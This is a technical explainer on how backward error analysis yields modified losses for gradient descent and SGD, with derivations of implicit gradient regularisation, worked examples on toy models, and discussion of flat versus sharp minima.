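# What stochastic gradient descent optimises: modified losses from backward error analysis

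## What does it mean to say that training optimises a different loss?

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the standard method for training neural networks. A network is a function with many adjustable numbers, its parameters θ, and training changes them to lower the loss L(θ), which measures how badly the network's outputs fit the training data. With N training examples, L is the average of N per-example losses. Because SGD moves in steps of finite size, it does not exactly follow the downhill path of L. Since 2020, researchers have shown that small enough steps follow the downhill path of a slightly different function more closely. The difference between the two functions depends on the size of the steps, how much data each step uses, and how the training program picks that data. Researchers find the modified function using backward error analysis, a method from numerical analysis that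 is much older than deep learning.

The gradient g = ∇L(θ) is the vector of first derivatives of the loss, and it points in the direction in which L rises fastest. The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives. Its eigenvalues λ give the curvature of the loss along a set of perpendicular directions. Full-batch gradient descent computes g from all N examples and makes the update

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − η g(θₖ),

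where the learning rate η sets the size of the step. SGD saves computation by replacing g with the gradient on a minibatch, a subset of B examples. One pass through the data is an epoch and takes m = N/B updates.

SGD can sample batches with or without replacement. Sampling without replacement, also called random reshuffling, shuffles the data at the start of each epoch, splits them into m batches and uses each batch once. Sampling with replacement draws each batch independently of the earlier ones, so in N draws some examples appear twice and others not at all. Practitioners mostly reshuffle, but much of the theory assumes independent draws.

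### Gradient descent as Euler's method

Let η shrink towards zero while the number of steps grows to match. The chain of straight steps closes up into a smooth curve, the solution of

dθ/dt = −∇L(θ).

This curve is gradient flow, the continuous path of steepest descent. Euler's method, the simplest way to trace it on a computer, takes the velocity at the current point, moves in a straight line at that velocity for a time η, and repeats. The velocity is −g, so the new point is θ − ηg, which is the gradient descent update. Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, start from this identity and from the fact that one step misses the curve by an amount of order η².

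For example, if the loss is L = ½λθ², with a single parameter θ, gradient flow over a time η multiplies θ by e^(−ηλ), while a gradient descent step of size η multiplies it by 1 − ηλ. With λ = 1, η = 0.5 and a starting value of θ = 1, the flow reaches 0.607 and the step reaches 0.5. The step goes too far because it uses the initial slope for the whole interval, even though the slope decreases as θ approaches the minimum.

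### Many minima with the same loss

On a parabola, the gap between the two paths hardly matters because both end at the bottom. Neural networks are different because they are usually overparameterised, meaning they have far more parameters than training examples. Cooper (2018), in *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks*, worked out the shape of the set of zero-loss solutions for such networks with squared error and smooth activation functions. Each example imposes one equation, "the output on this input equals this target", and each equation typically removes one dimension from the space of parameters. With p parameters and N examples, the solutions therefore form a smooth surface of dimension p − N. At every point on this surface, the Hessian has N positive eigenvalues and p − N zero eigenvalues.

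The theorem may require an arbitrarily small change to the data, and it allows the surface to be empty. Cooper proves that solutions exist for very wide feedforward networks, those whose last hidden layer has at least as many units as there are examples. According to the follow-up *The critical locus of overparameterized neural networks* (2020), real networks are usually narrower than that, and solutions for them are expected but not proved to exist. The same paper shows that fitting N examples with b outputs each removes bN dimensions. A network with ten million parameters that fits 50,000 images with ten outputs each would still have 9.5 million dimensions of perfect solutions. *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2021) starts from networks with isolated global minima and proves that adding one neuron to each layer joins these minima into a single connected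 zero-loss set, which is a manifold of minima.

Barrett and Dherin study a small model with two parameters, a and b, and output abx. For the single training example x = 1, y = 1, the loss is ½(1 − ab)², which is zero at every point on the hyperbola ab = 1. These points differ in sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian H, which is a² + b² here. The sharpness is 2 at (1, 1) and about 100 at (10, 0.1), so a small step in the direction of greatest curvature raises the loss about fifty times as much at the second point. Minima like (1, 1) are called flat, and minima like (10, 0.1) are called sharp.

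Flatter minima do not necessarily do better on new data, though many researchers expect them to. In the toy model, (1, 1) is flatter than (10, 0.1), but both compute the same function and so make the same predictions on any test data. For real networks, the link between flatness and test performance is disputed. *Conflicting Biases at the Edge of Stability* (Matveev, Fojtik and colleagues, 2025) cites studies that found little correlation between sharpness and test performance, and some in which sharper minima did better.

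Networks that fit the training data equally well can behave differently on other data. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) trained a small image classifier with SGD at a low learning rate and varied only the scale of the random starting parameters. Training accuracy always exceeded 99.5%, but test accuracy ranged from 58.6% to about 85%. Training for 5,000 epochs left this spread essentially unchanged, though a well-tuned recipe with a larger learning rate, momentum, weight decay and augmented data removed it. When the minima form a manifold, the starting point and the path from it decide which solution training reaches, so anything that changes the path can change the solution.

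The learning rate that gives the best test accuracy is often larger than the one that gives the lowest training loss. In *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021) trained an image classifier for 6,400 epochs at a range of constant learning rates. Training accuracy was best at η = 2⁻¹⁰ (about 0.001), while test accuracy was best at η = 2⁻⁶ (about 0.016), which is sixteen times larger. This puzzle motivates the whole line of work, and theorems about convergence speed do not explain it because they concern how fast the training loss falls. If a larger step leads to a worse value of the training loss L but a better network, it would help to know what the larger step was lowering instead.

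### Forward error and backward error

Numerical analysts describe the error in a computed answer in two ways. *What Is Backward Error?* (Nick Higham, 2020) defines the forward error as the distance between the computed answer and the true one, and the backward error as the smallest change to the input that would make the computed answer exactly right. If 1.4 is used to approximate √2, the forward error is about 0.014. The backward error is 0.04, because 1.4 is the exact square root of 1.96. If the 2 came from a measurement accurate to only one decimal place, the true value could be 1.96, so 1.4 is as good an answer as the data can support.

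James Wilkinson developed and popularised this way of thinking in the 1950s and 1960s. Hammarling and Higham describe how he came to it. During the Second World War he solved twelve linear equations on a desk computer, carrying ten digits, and concluded from the intermediate results that his answer could have at most six correct figures. But when he put the answer back into the equations, the two sides agreed to ten figures. The general idea came only later, from eigenvalue problems on the PILOT ACE, an early computer at Britain's National Physical Laboratory. Suppose the machine returns an eigenvalue s and a unit eigenvector v of a matrix A, with a small leftover r = Av − sv. Then s and v are an exact eigenvalue and eigenvector of the matrix A − rvᵀ, which is close to A, so the machine has solved a nearby problem exactly. Wilkinson credited John von Neumann and Herman Goldstine with the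 first such analysis, in 1947.

For a differential equation, the input to alter is the equation itself. Forward analysis measures how far the numerical steps are from the original equation's exact solution. Backward analysis looks for an altered equation, the modified flow, whose exact solution passes through the steps. Hairer, Wanner and Lubich (2002), in *Backward Error Analysis and Structure Preservation*, note that the idea's value for differential equations became clear long after Wilkinson. The survey *Splitting Methods for differential equations* (2024) cites a 1986 paper by Griffiths and Sanz-Serna for the modified equation.

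A modified equation can explain the character of an error as well as its size. In *Challenges in Geometric Numerical Integration*, Hairer applies Euler's method to a particle moving without friction in a double well. The true motion follows a closed curve, but the numerical solution spirals outwards. A forward analysis would show only that the distance between them grows. Euler's method is in effect solving a modified equation in which the resting points at the bottoms of the wells are sources, so nearby motion spirals away from them and the outward drift is expected.

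The parabola from before gives the simplest case of the same thing in optimisation. Gradient descent with λ = 1 and η = 0.5 halves θ at every step. Regis and Chewi (2026), in *Rod Flow*, point out that the smooth curve through such a sequence has a logarithm in its rate. Here it is gradient flow on a parabola of curvature −ln(1 − ηλ)/η, which is 1.386 where the original had 1. Someone who saw only the sequence 1, 0.5, 0.25 could not tell gradient descent on the first parabola from gradient flow on the second. Now add a second parameter with curvature 0.1. Its modified curvature is 0.103, an increase of under 3%, against 39% in the steep direction. Finite steps speed up descent more where the loss is steep, so in two dimensions the path bends. (All this needs ηλ < 1. Beyond that the steps jump from one side of the minimum to the other, and no flow of this kind passes through them.)

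General losses have no such closed formula. Instead one writes the modified flow as a series,

dθ/dt = −∇L(θ) + η f₁(θ) + η² f₂(θ) + …,

and chooses f₁, f₂ and the rest so that the solution matches the steps at each power of η. Hairer and Lubich, in *The life-span of backward error analysis for numerical integrators*, note that the series usually diverges, so a rigorous analysis has to cut it off somewhere. "The steps solve a nearby problem exactly" is then true only to a stated order. Where the remaining terms form the gradient of some function, that function (with its sign reversed) is a modified loss. Barrett and Dherin kept one correction for full-batch gradient descent and obtained L + (η/4)‖∇L‖². As far as they knew, nobody had previously used the method to study implicit regularisation in such optimisers, that is, a preference among solutions that nobody wrote into the loss. Smith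 and colleagues carried the analysis over to minibatches in 2021.

The modified loss is the loss on which *gradient flow*, the continuous path of steepest descent, would pass through, or very near, the points that gradient descent visits. It is useful because a smooth downhill path is much easier to reason about than a sequence of jumps, but gradient descent does not have to compute it. The modified loss enters only through this comparison with a continuous path, because each step of full-batch gradient descent moves along −∇L by definition. For example, Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, look for an implicit penalty R by writing each update as −η∇(L + R) and attributing to R any gap between the update and the loss gradient. Applied literally to one full-batch step, that equation gives ∇R = 0.

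### An average, a single run, or a slow drift

With minibatches the claim becomes ambiguous, because SGD from a given start no longer has a single path.

Smith and colleagues claim that, for small η, the average endpoint of one epoch lies close to gradient flow on their modified loss. The average is over every possible order of m fixed batches, with each run starting from the same point. Individual runs need not end there. Suppose two batches have losses ½(θ − 1)² and ½(θ + 1)², so that L has its minimum at θ = 0, and training starts at that minimum with η = 0.1. Using the first batch first moves θ to 0.1 and then to −0.01, while the opposite order ends at +0.01. The average endpoint is 0, which neither run reaches. The scatter here is of size η², and Smith and colleagues find that under reshuffling the scatter and the correction to the average are generally both of order η². The average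 is therefore only an approximate guide to where a typical run ends.

*Implicit regularisation in stochastic gradient descent* (2023) instead describes a single run, with the batches and their order known. The resulting loss contains terms that are missing from the average. For example, from the second step on, one term favours points where the current gradient lines up with the gradient at the previous step. This loss is more precise, but it changes with every reshuffle and depends on the points the run has already visited, so different runs do not share one fixed loss.

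A separate body of work studies training after L has stopped falling. *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* (2021) analyses how noise slowly moves the parameters along a manifold of minima. A standard source of this noise is label noise, a fresh random error added to the target at each step, which keeps the minibatch gradients from vanishing even when the network fits the clean data perfectly. In *Simplicity Bias via Global Convergence of Sharpness Minimization* (2024), gradient flow first carries the parameters to the manifold, and they then drift along it towards the lowest trace of the Hessian (the sum of its eigenvalues) while L stays close to zero. The drift depends on the noise. *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* (2021) observes that ordinary minibatch SGD does not move if it starts where every example is fitted, because each batch gradient is zero there.

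During such a drift, training lowers a function on the manifold, and the minimum of this function can lie in unexpected places. In *Learning the identity* (2026), two-layer linear networks learn to copy their input, which many pairs of layers can do equally well. The label noise determines which pair SGD reaches. When the noise variance in one of two directions is v, in theory the first layer multiplies that direction by v^(1/4) and the second layer reverses the scaling. For v = 10⁻⁴, the first layer multiplies by 0.1 and the second by 10. Trained networks settle near the predicted values, and nearer at the smaller of two learning rates.

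The average and the drift also apply over very different numbers of updates. The one-epoch result of Smith and colleagues assumes that mη is small, which at η = 0.01 means far fewer than 100 updates. The drift in *Simplicity Bias via Global Convergence of Sharpness Minimization* takes on the order of 1/η² updates, or 10,000 at the same learning rate, up to constants that depend on the problem. A proof of one claim therefore doesn't show whether the other holds, even where the same squared gradients appear in both.

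## How is the modified loss of full-batch gradient descent derived?

We find the corrections in the modified flow by comparing where the flow ends after time η with where one gradient descent step ends. With full batches, this takes a few lines of calculus.

Write f = −g for the velocity of gradient flow. The modified flow is

dθ/dt = F(θ), with F = f + ηf₁ + η²f₂ + …,

where f₁, f₂ and the later terms are the unknowns. Its solution has a Taylor series in time,

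θ(η) = θ + ηθ′ + (η²/2)θ″ + (η³/6)θ‴ + …,

in which θ′, θ″ and θ‴ are time derivatives at the start. The velocity θ′ is F itself. The acceleration comes from the chain rule. Velocity depends on position, and position changes at velocity F, so θ″ = F′F, where F′ is the Jacobian of F (the matrix of its first derivatives).

Now sort the terms by powers of η. The velocity contributes f + ηf₁. The acceleration contributes f′f, plus terms that carry at least one more factor of η. Because f = −g, its Jacobian is −H, and the two minus signs cancel to give f′f = Hg. Hence

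θ(η) = θ − ηg + η²(f₁ + ½Hg) + terms of order η³ and higher.

The gradient descent step ends at θ − ηg exactly, with nothing at order η². The two endpoints agree at that order only if the bracket is zero, so

f₁ = −½Hg.

If f₁ were 0, the equation would be ordinary gradient flow, which ends at θ − ηg + ½η²Hg, where Hg is the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move along g. *Learning the identity* describes the correction as cancelling the displacement ½η²Hg.

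For a modified loss to exist, f₁ must also be minus the gradient of some function. Take ‖g‖² = Σⱼ gⱼ² and differentiate it with respect to θᵢ. The result is 2Σⱼ gⱼ ∂gⱼ/∂θᵢ, and since ∂gⱼ/∂θᵢ is an entry of the Hessian, this is the i-th component of 2Hg. So ∇‖∇L‖² = 2Hg, and

f₁ = −½Hg = −¼∇‖∇L‖².

To first order in η, the modified flow is therefore

dθ/dt = −∇[L + (η/4)‖∇L‖²].

The expression in square brackets is Barrett and Dherin's modified loss, and its second term is the implicit gradient regularization. The factor of 1/4 is the 1/2 from the Taylor series times another 1/2, which cancels the 2 from differentiating a square.

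Only the last step of the derivation used the fact that f is a gradient. Regis and Chewi give a general formula in which any update θ + ηV(θ) has the corrected velocity V − (η/2)V′V. For example, if a point (x, y) circles the origin with velocity V = (−y, x), then V′V = (−x, −y), and the correction (η/2)(x, y) points straight outwards. Euler's method therefore makes circular motion spiral outwards, much as it did in Hairer's double well.

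### The same term by counting small steps

The Taylor series gives the right answer but little intuition for where the ½Hg comes from, so Smith and colleagues offer a second derivation. They follow the modified flow by taking n Euler steps of length η/n and letting n go to infinity.

Each tiny step uses the velocity at a point that all the earlier tiny steps have shifted. To leading order, every pair of an earlier and a later step adds (η/n)²F′F to the final position. There are n(n−1)/2 such pairs. Ten tiny steps make 45 pairs, for a total of 0.45η²F′F, and the coefficient approaches ½ as n grows. Gradient flow thus gains the term ½η²Hg because it keeps updating the gradient along the way. A step of gradient descent lacks this term because it evaluates the gradient only once, so there are no pairs. The same counting works for minibatches, where each step of an epoch uses a different gradient.

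### What the correction does along each direction

The effect is easiest to see along the eigenvectors of the Hessian, which is how *On a continuous time model of gradient descent dynamics and instability* (Rosca, Wu and colleagues, 2023) writes the flows. Gradient flow moves along an eigenvector with velocity −gᵢ, where gᵢ is the component of the gradient in that direction. The first-order modified flow moves with velocity −(1 + ηλ/2)gᵢ, where λ is the curvature in that direction. With η = 0.1, the factor in brackets is 1.5 for a curvature of 10 and 1.005 for a curvature of 0.1.

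Calling the extra term a "penalty" can therefore mislead, because in a valley it makes the descent faster. ‖∇L‖² also decreases towards the bottom, so its gradient adds to the gradient of L. The term changes only the speed of descent when there is one parameter, but it also changes the path when there are several.

Where the curvature is negative, as on the way off a saddle point, the factor drops below 1. With λ = −1 and η = 0.1, gradient flow multiplies the distance from the saddle by 1.1052, because the slope steepens as the point moves away. The gradient descent step uses only the slope at the starting point, so it multiplies the distance by 1.1. Flow on the modified loss multiplies it by 1.0997. Rosca and colleagues note that gradient descent and gradient flow coincide where Hg = 0, because the gradient does not change along the path.

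### How much closer the modified flow is

Barrett and Dherin proved that if L is sufficiently differentiable and gradient flow on L + (η/4)‖∇L‖² starts from the same point as a gradient descent step, the two are a distance of order η³ apart after one step. For gradient flow on L, the distance is of order η². The proof is the matching argument above, in which the choice of f₁ removes the η² term, so the first remaining term is of order η³.

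The parabola L = ½λθ² shows the sizes involved. Its gradient is λθ, so the modified loss is

½λθ² + (η/4)λ²θ² = ½λ(1 + ηλ/2)θ²,

another parabola, with its curvature raised from λ to λ(1 + ηλ/2). For λ = 1 and η = 0.1 the new curvature is 1.05. One gradient descent step multiplies θ by 0.9, gradient flow on L by e^(−0.1) = 0.9048, and flow on the modified loss by e^(−0.105) = 0.9003. The table adds the case of half the learning rate, and also follows each method for a total time of 1 (ten steps of 0.1, or twenty of 0.05).

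| Factor multiplying θ | η = 0.1, one step | η = 0.05, one step | η = 0.1, ten steps | η = 0.05, twenty steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 0.90000 | 0.95000 | 0.34868 | 0.35849 |
| Gradient flow on L | 0.90484 | 0.95123 | 0.36788 | 0.36788 |
| Gradient flow on the modified loss | 0.90032 | 0.95004 | 0.34994 | 0.35880 |

Halving η cuts the one-step error of gradient flow on L about fourfold, from 0.00484 to 0.00123, as expected for an error of order η². It cuts the error of the modified flow about eightfold, from 0.00032 to 0.00004, which fits order η³.

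Over a fixed training time, the error is one order lower in η than the error per step. A time T contains T/η steps, so errors of size η³ add up to an error of order η². In the table, halving the learning rate roughly halves the error of gradient flow at time 1 (from 0.0192 to 0.0094) and cuts that of the modified flow by a factor of about four (from 0.00126 to 0.00031). Cattaneo and Shigida (2025), in *Modified Loss of Momentum Gradient Descent*, prove a bound of this kind for gradient descent with momentum, a variant in which each step also uses earlier gradients, with less weight on older ones. With the first correction included, the flow stays within a constant times η² of the iterates for any fixed T. The constant depends on T and on the size of the derivatives of L, so the bound alone does not determine how accurate the approximation is for a particular network and learning rate.

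The derivation also requires the loss L to be smooth. The error estimate uses third derivatives of L, and Smith and colleagues point out that the full series assumes the flow's velocity is analytic near the current parameters, meaning that its Taylor series converges to it. Many networks use the ReLU activation, which replaces negative inputs with zero and so has a kink at zero. Their loss has no Hessian at parameters where a unit's input is exactly zero. Barrett and Dherin's own digit-recognition networks use ReLU, so the theorem applies to them only on stretches of the path that cross no kink.

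### The second-order term

The same matching gives f₂, with more terms to keep track of. Three parts of the Taylor series contribute at order η³:

- the velocity gives f₂;
- half the acceleration gives ½(f′f₁ + f₁′f);
- a sixth of θ‴ gives (1/6)(f′f′f + f″[f,f]), where f″[f,f] means the second derivatives of f applied twice to f.

They must add up to zero, because a gradient descent step has no η³ term either. Now put in f₁ = −½f′f. Its derivative along f is f₁′f = −½(f″[f,f] + f′f′f), so the acceleration part becomes −½f′f′f − ¼f″[f,f]. Solving for f₂ gives

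f₂ = (½ − 1/6)f′f′f + (¼ − 1/6)f″[f,f] = (1/3)f′f′f + (1/12)f″[f,f].

With f = −g this is

f₂ = −(1/12)(∇³L[g,g] + 4HHg),

where ∇³L[g,g] is the vector whose i-th component sums the third derivatives ∂ᵢ∂ⱼ∂ₖL times gⱼgₖ over all j and k. Rosca and colleagues print the same expression and show that it brings the one-step error down to order η⁴. The momentum formula of Cattaneo and Shigida reduces to it when the momentum is zero. Each further correction buys one more power of η, so keeping the terms up to fₙ leaves a one-step error of order η^(n+2). (Barrett and Dherin's appendix gives η^(n+1), which is one power short of their own theorem.)

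It would be natural to integrate f₂ and add another penalty to the loss. In general this is impossible. The obvious candidate is gᵀHg, whose gradient is

∇(gᵀHg) = ∇³L[g,g] + 2HHg.

This has the right ingredients in the wrong proportion, since f₂ needs four parts of HHg to one of ∇³L[g,g]. Splitting off what fits leaves

f₂ = −(1/12)∇(gᵀHg) − (1/6)HHg,

so f₂ is a gradient only where HHg is one. A gradient field has to pass a symmetry test. If a field with components P and Q is the gradient of a function of a and b, then ∂Q/∂a and ∂P/∂b are both the mixed second derivative of that function, and they must agree.

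The two-parameter model L = ½(1 − ab)² fails the test. Its gradient is −(1 − ab)(b, a), and its Hessian has b² and a² on the diagonal and 2ab − 1 off it. At the point (1, 0), the b-component of HHg changes with a at a rate of −6, but the a-component changes with b at a rate of −4. In general the two rates differ by −2(1 − ab)(a⁴ − b⁴), which is zero only on the hyperbola of minima, ab = 1, and on the lines a = ±b. Around any other point, f₂ is therefore not the negative gradient of any function.

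Cattaneo and Shigida remark that, from second order in η on, the right-hand side of the modified flow is in general not a gradient. Gradient descent therefore follows gradient flow on a modified loss in general only to first order in η. At second order, the steps follow a gradient flow plus an extra term, −(η²/6)HHg, which need not be the gradient of any loss.

Barrett and Dherin's appendix gives a recursion for the higher-order terms that assumes every correction is a gradient. The recursion gives the correct f₂, because that step assumes only that f₁ is a gradient. Computing f₃ this way also requires f₂ to be a gradient, so the result is generally wrong.

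### When the second-order term is a gradient

With one parameter there is no problem, because every continuous function of one variable is the derivative of another. Quadratic losses are also safe in any number of dimensions. Their third derivatives vanish, so ∇(gᵀHg) = 2HHg and

f₂ = −(1/3)HHg = −(1/6)∇(gᵀHg).

The modified loss of a quadratic, to second order, is therefore

L + (η/4)‖∇L‖² + (η²/6)gᵀHg.

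For the parabola this raises the curvature to λ(1 + ηλ/2 + η²λ²/3). These are the opening terms of −ln(1 − ηλ)/η, the exact curvature of the flow that passes through the steps. Rosca and colleagues prove that the pattern goes on. For any loss, the part of the correction at order ηⁿ that contains no third or higher derivatives is −HⁿG/(n + 1), with G standing here for the gradient g. On a quadratic there is nothing else, so the whole series is the gradient of a function as long as ηλ stays below 1 in every direction. (Above that the series diverges.)

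*Neural Thermodynamics* (Ziyin, Xu and Chuang, 2025) gives the same first-order term, but its second-order term is (η²/2)gᵀHg, with a coefficient of ½ instead of 1/6. The parabola with λ = 1 and η = 0.1 shows that 1/6 is correct. That coefficient gives a curvature of 1.0533 and multiplies θ by 0.90002 over one step, where the true factor is 0.9. A coefficient of ½ gives a curvature of 1.06 and a factor of 0.8994. Its error of 0.00058 is larger than the 0.00032 error with no second-order term, so the ½ must be a slip. The slip has little effect on the rest of the paper, which uses the first-order term.

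### The penalty as a slope

Barrett and Dherin also give the first-order term a geometric meaning. Picture the loss as a surface over the space of parameters, with L(θ) as the height. At each point, the vector (−g, 1) is perpendicular to the surface. Its length is √(1 + ‖g‖²), so the angle α between it and the vertical satisfies cos α = 1/√(1 + ‖g‖²). The surface tilts away from the horizontal by the same angle. Since 1/cos²α = 1 + tan²α, it follows that

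tan α = ‖g‖.

The tangent of the tilt is the slope, which is the rise divided by the horizontal distance. The modified loss is then L + (η/4) × slope².

For example, a gradient of (3, 4) means a slope of 5, so at η = 0.1 the penalty is 0.025 × 25 = 0.625. The length of a gradient descent step is η times the slope, here 0.5. The penalty therefore also equals the squared step length divided by 4η, and for a given η it is large exactly when the step is long.

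From this reading, Barrett and Dherin predict that larger learning rates lead to flatter minima. The theorem supports a claim about slopes along the training path, but the claim about minima needs a further argument, because "flat" can mean having a small slope, which is a first derivative, or low sharpness, which is a second derivative. The minima (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) of the two-parameter model differ widely in sharpness, but the slope is zero at both, and so is the penalty. Any preference between them has to come from the slopes along the training path.

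### Why the number of parameters drops out

Barrett and Dherin write the penalty in a form that seems to depend on the size of the network. For a network with p parameters, they define a regulariser R as the mean of the squared gradient components, R = ‖∇L‖²/p, and multiply it by a regularisation rate of ηp/4. From this rate, they conclude that implicit regularisation is stronger for larger networks and larger learning rates.

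The number of parameters p cancels when the rate, ηp/4, is multiplied by the mean, R = ‖∇L‖²/p. The theorem therefore gives a penalty of (η/4)‖∇L‖² for a network of any size, and splitting it into a rate and a mean is only a choice of notation. For example, if two networks both have ‖∇L‖² = 1 and η = 0.1, but one has ten thousand parameters and the other has a million, the rates are 250 and 25,000 and the values of R are 0.0001 and 0.000001. The penalty is 0.025 for both.

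The split does matter for interpreting their experiments. They trained five-layer networks on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with 50 to 1,600 units per layer and learning rates from 0.0005 to 0.5. Among networks that fitted the training data perfectly, those with a larger ηp/4 had a smaller R and a higher test accuracy. Going from 50 to 1,600 units multiplies the number of parameters more than a hundredfold, so R would fall by the same factor even if ‖∇L‖² did not change. The fall in R with width is therefore weak evidence for the theory. The correlation between width and test accuracy is not conclusive either, since wider networks could do better for other reasons. Comparing learning rates at a fixed width avoids this problem because p stays the same.

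Network size can still affect the penalty through the gradient itself. Suppose a model has a single weight w and loss ½w². If we replace w with a sum of k parameters, each has gradient w, so ‖∇L‖² grows from w² to kw² and the penalty grows k-fold. If we also divide the sum by √k, each parameter has gradient w/√k, and ‖∇L‖² returns to w². Both versions have k parameters and can represent the same values of w, so the size of the penalty depends on how the network scales its parameters' contributions and can't be determined from the parameter count alone.

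## How can a penalty that vanishes at every minimum change which minimum is reached?

The penalty (η/4)‖∇L‖² cannot rank minima because it is zero at all of them. Barrett and Dherin prove that every local minimum of a non-negative loss L is also a local minimum of the modified loss. Near a local minimum, L is at least as high as it is at the minimum, and the penalty is zero at the minimum and never negative elsewhere, so their sum is also lowest there. The two losses also reach zero at the same parameters.

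Barrett and Dherin remark that, for the same reason, the penalty does not help gradient descent escape local minima. As long as the steps stay close to the modified flow, a run that has entered the basin of a minimum stays there. *Special Properties of Gradient Descent with Large Learning Rates* (2022) sets out to show that larger steps let gradient descent avoid certain minima, but the modified loss does not describe steps of that size.

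The penalty can change the route the parameters take. In a valley whose floor is a line of minima, let s be the position along the floor, z the distance from it, and L = ½λ(s)z², where the curvature λ varies along the valley. Close to the floor the slope is about λz, so the penalty is about (η/4)λ²z² = (η/2)λL. At the same height above the floor, the penalty is larger where the valley is narrower, and its gradient pushes the parameters towards the wider part. The push shrinks with z² and vanishes at the floor, but by then the parameters have already moved some way along the valley.

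Gradient flow on L alone also drifts towards the wider part, because L falls in that direction. The penalty increases this drift relative to the descent by a factor of about 1 + ηλ/2.

On some losses, the penalty cannot change which minimum is reached. The modified flow has velocity −(g + (η/2)Hg), so the penalty changes only the speed where Hg is parallel to g and has no effect where Hg = 0. Dherin and Rosca (2024), in *Corridor Geometry in Gradient-Based Optimization*, call regions where Hg = 0 corridors and prove that they are the only regions where gradient descent lands exactly on the gradient flow path.

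### An exact law for the two-parameter model

For a general training example, the loss of Barrett and Dherin's two-parameter model is L = ½r², where r = y − abx is the residual, and the minima lie on the hyperbola ab = y/x. Gradient flow obeys

da/dt = bxr, db/dt = axr,

so the rate of change of a² − b² is 2abxr − 2abxr = 0. Call a² − b² the imbalance. Gradient flow conserves it, and the starting point therefore fixes which minimum the flow reaches.

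A gradient descent step replaces a with a + ηxrb and b with b + ηxra. Square both and subtract. The cross terms cancel, which leaves

new imbalance = (1 − η²r²x²) × old imbalance.

This law is exact. With x = y = 1, a = 2, b = 1 and η = 0.1, the residual is −1, and one step gives a = 1.9 and b = 0.8. The imbalance falls from 3 to 3.61 − 0.64 = 2.97. *Gradient Descent Converges Linearly to Flatter Minima than Gradient Flow* (Beneventano and Woodworth, 2025) derives the same law for a version with many pairs of parameters and explains it geometrically. The gradient flow path curves away from the origin, while a gradient descent step follows the tangent, so it lands on the inner side of the curve, closer to the line a = b.

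The modified loss predicts the same shrinkage to leading order. Here ‖∇L‖² = x²r²(a² + b²) = 2x²(a² + b²)L, so the modified loss is

L × (1 + (η/2)x²(a² + b²)).

The penalty's gradient has two parts. One is a multiple of ∇L, so it conserves the imbalance, as gradient flow does. The other adds a velocity of −ηx²L·(a, b), which points towards the origin and changes the imbalance at the rate −2ηx²L(a² − b²) = −ηx²r²(a² − b²). Over a time η, this multiplies the imbalance by about 1 − η²r²x², which is the factor for one gradient descent step.

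A smaller imbalance means a flatter minimum because

(a² + b²)² = (a² − b²)² + 4(ab)²,

and ab has the same value, y/x, at every minimum. Reducing the size of the imbalance therefore reduces the squared norm a² + b², and with it the sharpness, which is x²(a² + b²) at a minimum. The flattest minima are the balanced ones, where a and b have equal size.

The table follows the example from (2, 1) to the end of training.

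| Path from (2, 1) | Final imbalance | Endpoint (a, b) | Sharpness there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient flow on L | 3.000 | (1.817, 0.550) | 3.606 |
| Gradient flow on the modified loss, η = 0.1 | 2.973 | (1.811, 0.552) | 3.583 |
| Gradient descent, η = 0.1 | 2.958 | (1.807, 0.554) | 3.570 |

The effect lowers the sharpness by only 1%. The modified loss accounts for nearly two thirds of the fall in the imbalance. It does not account for the rest because r² shrinks continuously along the modified flow, whereas gradient descent keeps r² at its starting value throughout each step, and the first step here nearly halves r. With η = 0.01, the modified flow accounts for about 95% of the fall over the first step.

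Larger networks, such as residual networks and Transformers, also have conserved quantities of this kind. *Transformative or Conservative?* (2025) proves that, if the gradients stay bounded, k steps of size η change such a quantity by at most order η²k. Over a fixed training time ηk, this bound is of order η, the same order as the implicit penalty.

### Why the shrinkage stops

Once r reaches zero, the factor 1 − η²r²x² is 1 and the imbalance stops changing. In the example above, the first step accounts for about 70% of the total fall, because r² is largest at the start. With x = 1, the final imbalance is roughly the initial one times exp(−η²Σr²), where the sum runs over all steps. Beneventano and Woodworth prove that, below a stated learning rate, gradient descent always ends with an imbalance that is smaller than gradient flow's but not zero.

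The exponent also depends on the learning rate. If each step multiplies r by 1 − ηc for a constant c, then Σr² is about r₀²/(2ηc), with r₀ the initial residual, and the exponent is about −ηr₀²/(2c). Doubling the learning rate or halving c therefore roughly doubles the exponent, but halving c also slows training. Beneventano and Woodworth describe this as a trade-off between fast convergence and strong regularisation. *On regularization of gradient descent, layer imbalance and flat minima* (2020) makes the same point for deeper linear networks, where the imbalance between layers may stay large if the loss falls to zero too fast. It suggests raising the learning rate when the loss gets small, to keep the loss within a certain range.

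Normalised gradient descent avoids the problem by dividing the gradient by its length, so its steps do not shrink with the residual r. A step of length δ multiplies the imbalance by 1 − δ²/(a² + b²), which does not depend on r. *Implicit regularization of normalized gradient descent* (Josz, 2026) proves that, for the loss (ab − 1)², this method almost surely converges to one of the flattest minima, (1, 1) or (−1, −1), if the steps start small enough and shrink towards zero slowly enough for the sum of their squares to be infinite. (The proof has 4δ² where the factor should have δ², but this does not affect the conclusion.) Noise can also keep the parameters moving after the loss has fallen. In a simulation in *On the Trajectories of SGD Without Replacement* (Beneventano, 2023), SGD travels along a manifold of minima towards the solution with the lowest norm.

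### Barrett and Dherin's trajectories

Barrett and Dherin simulated the model with x = 1 and y = 0.6, starting from (2.8, 3.5) and from (75, 74.925). At a very small learning rate, gradient descent followed gradient flow. At a moderate learning rate, it took a longer path to a different minimum with a smaller norm, and the modified flow matched this path better than the original flow. They also added an explicit penalty μ‖∇L‖² to the loss and ran gradient descent on the new loss with tiny steps. This led to minima in what they call the flattest region, which they say implicit regularisation cannot reach because the necessary learning rate would make gradient descent diverge.

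Their settings are enough to calculate where the runs starting at (2.8, 3.5) end. The table also includes a run at η = 0.1, which is not one of theirs. Since x = 1, the sharpness equals a² + b².

| Run from (2.8, 3.5) | Sharpness at the endpoint |
|---|---|
| Gradient flow on L | 4.57 |
| Gradient descent, η = 0.001 | 4.56 |
| Gradient descent, η = 0.025 | 4.18 |
| Gradient flow with the explicit penalty, μ = 0.25 | 3.1 |
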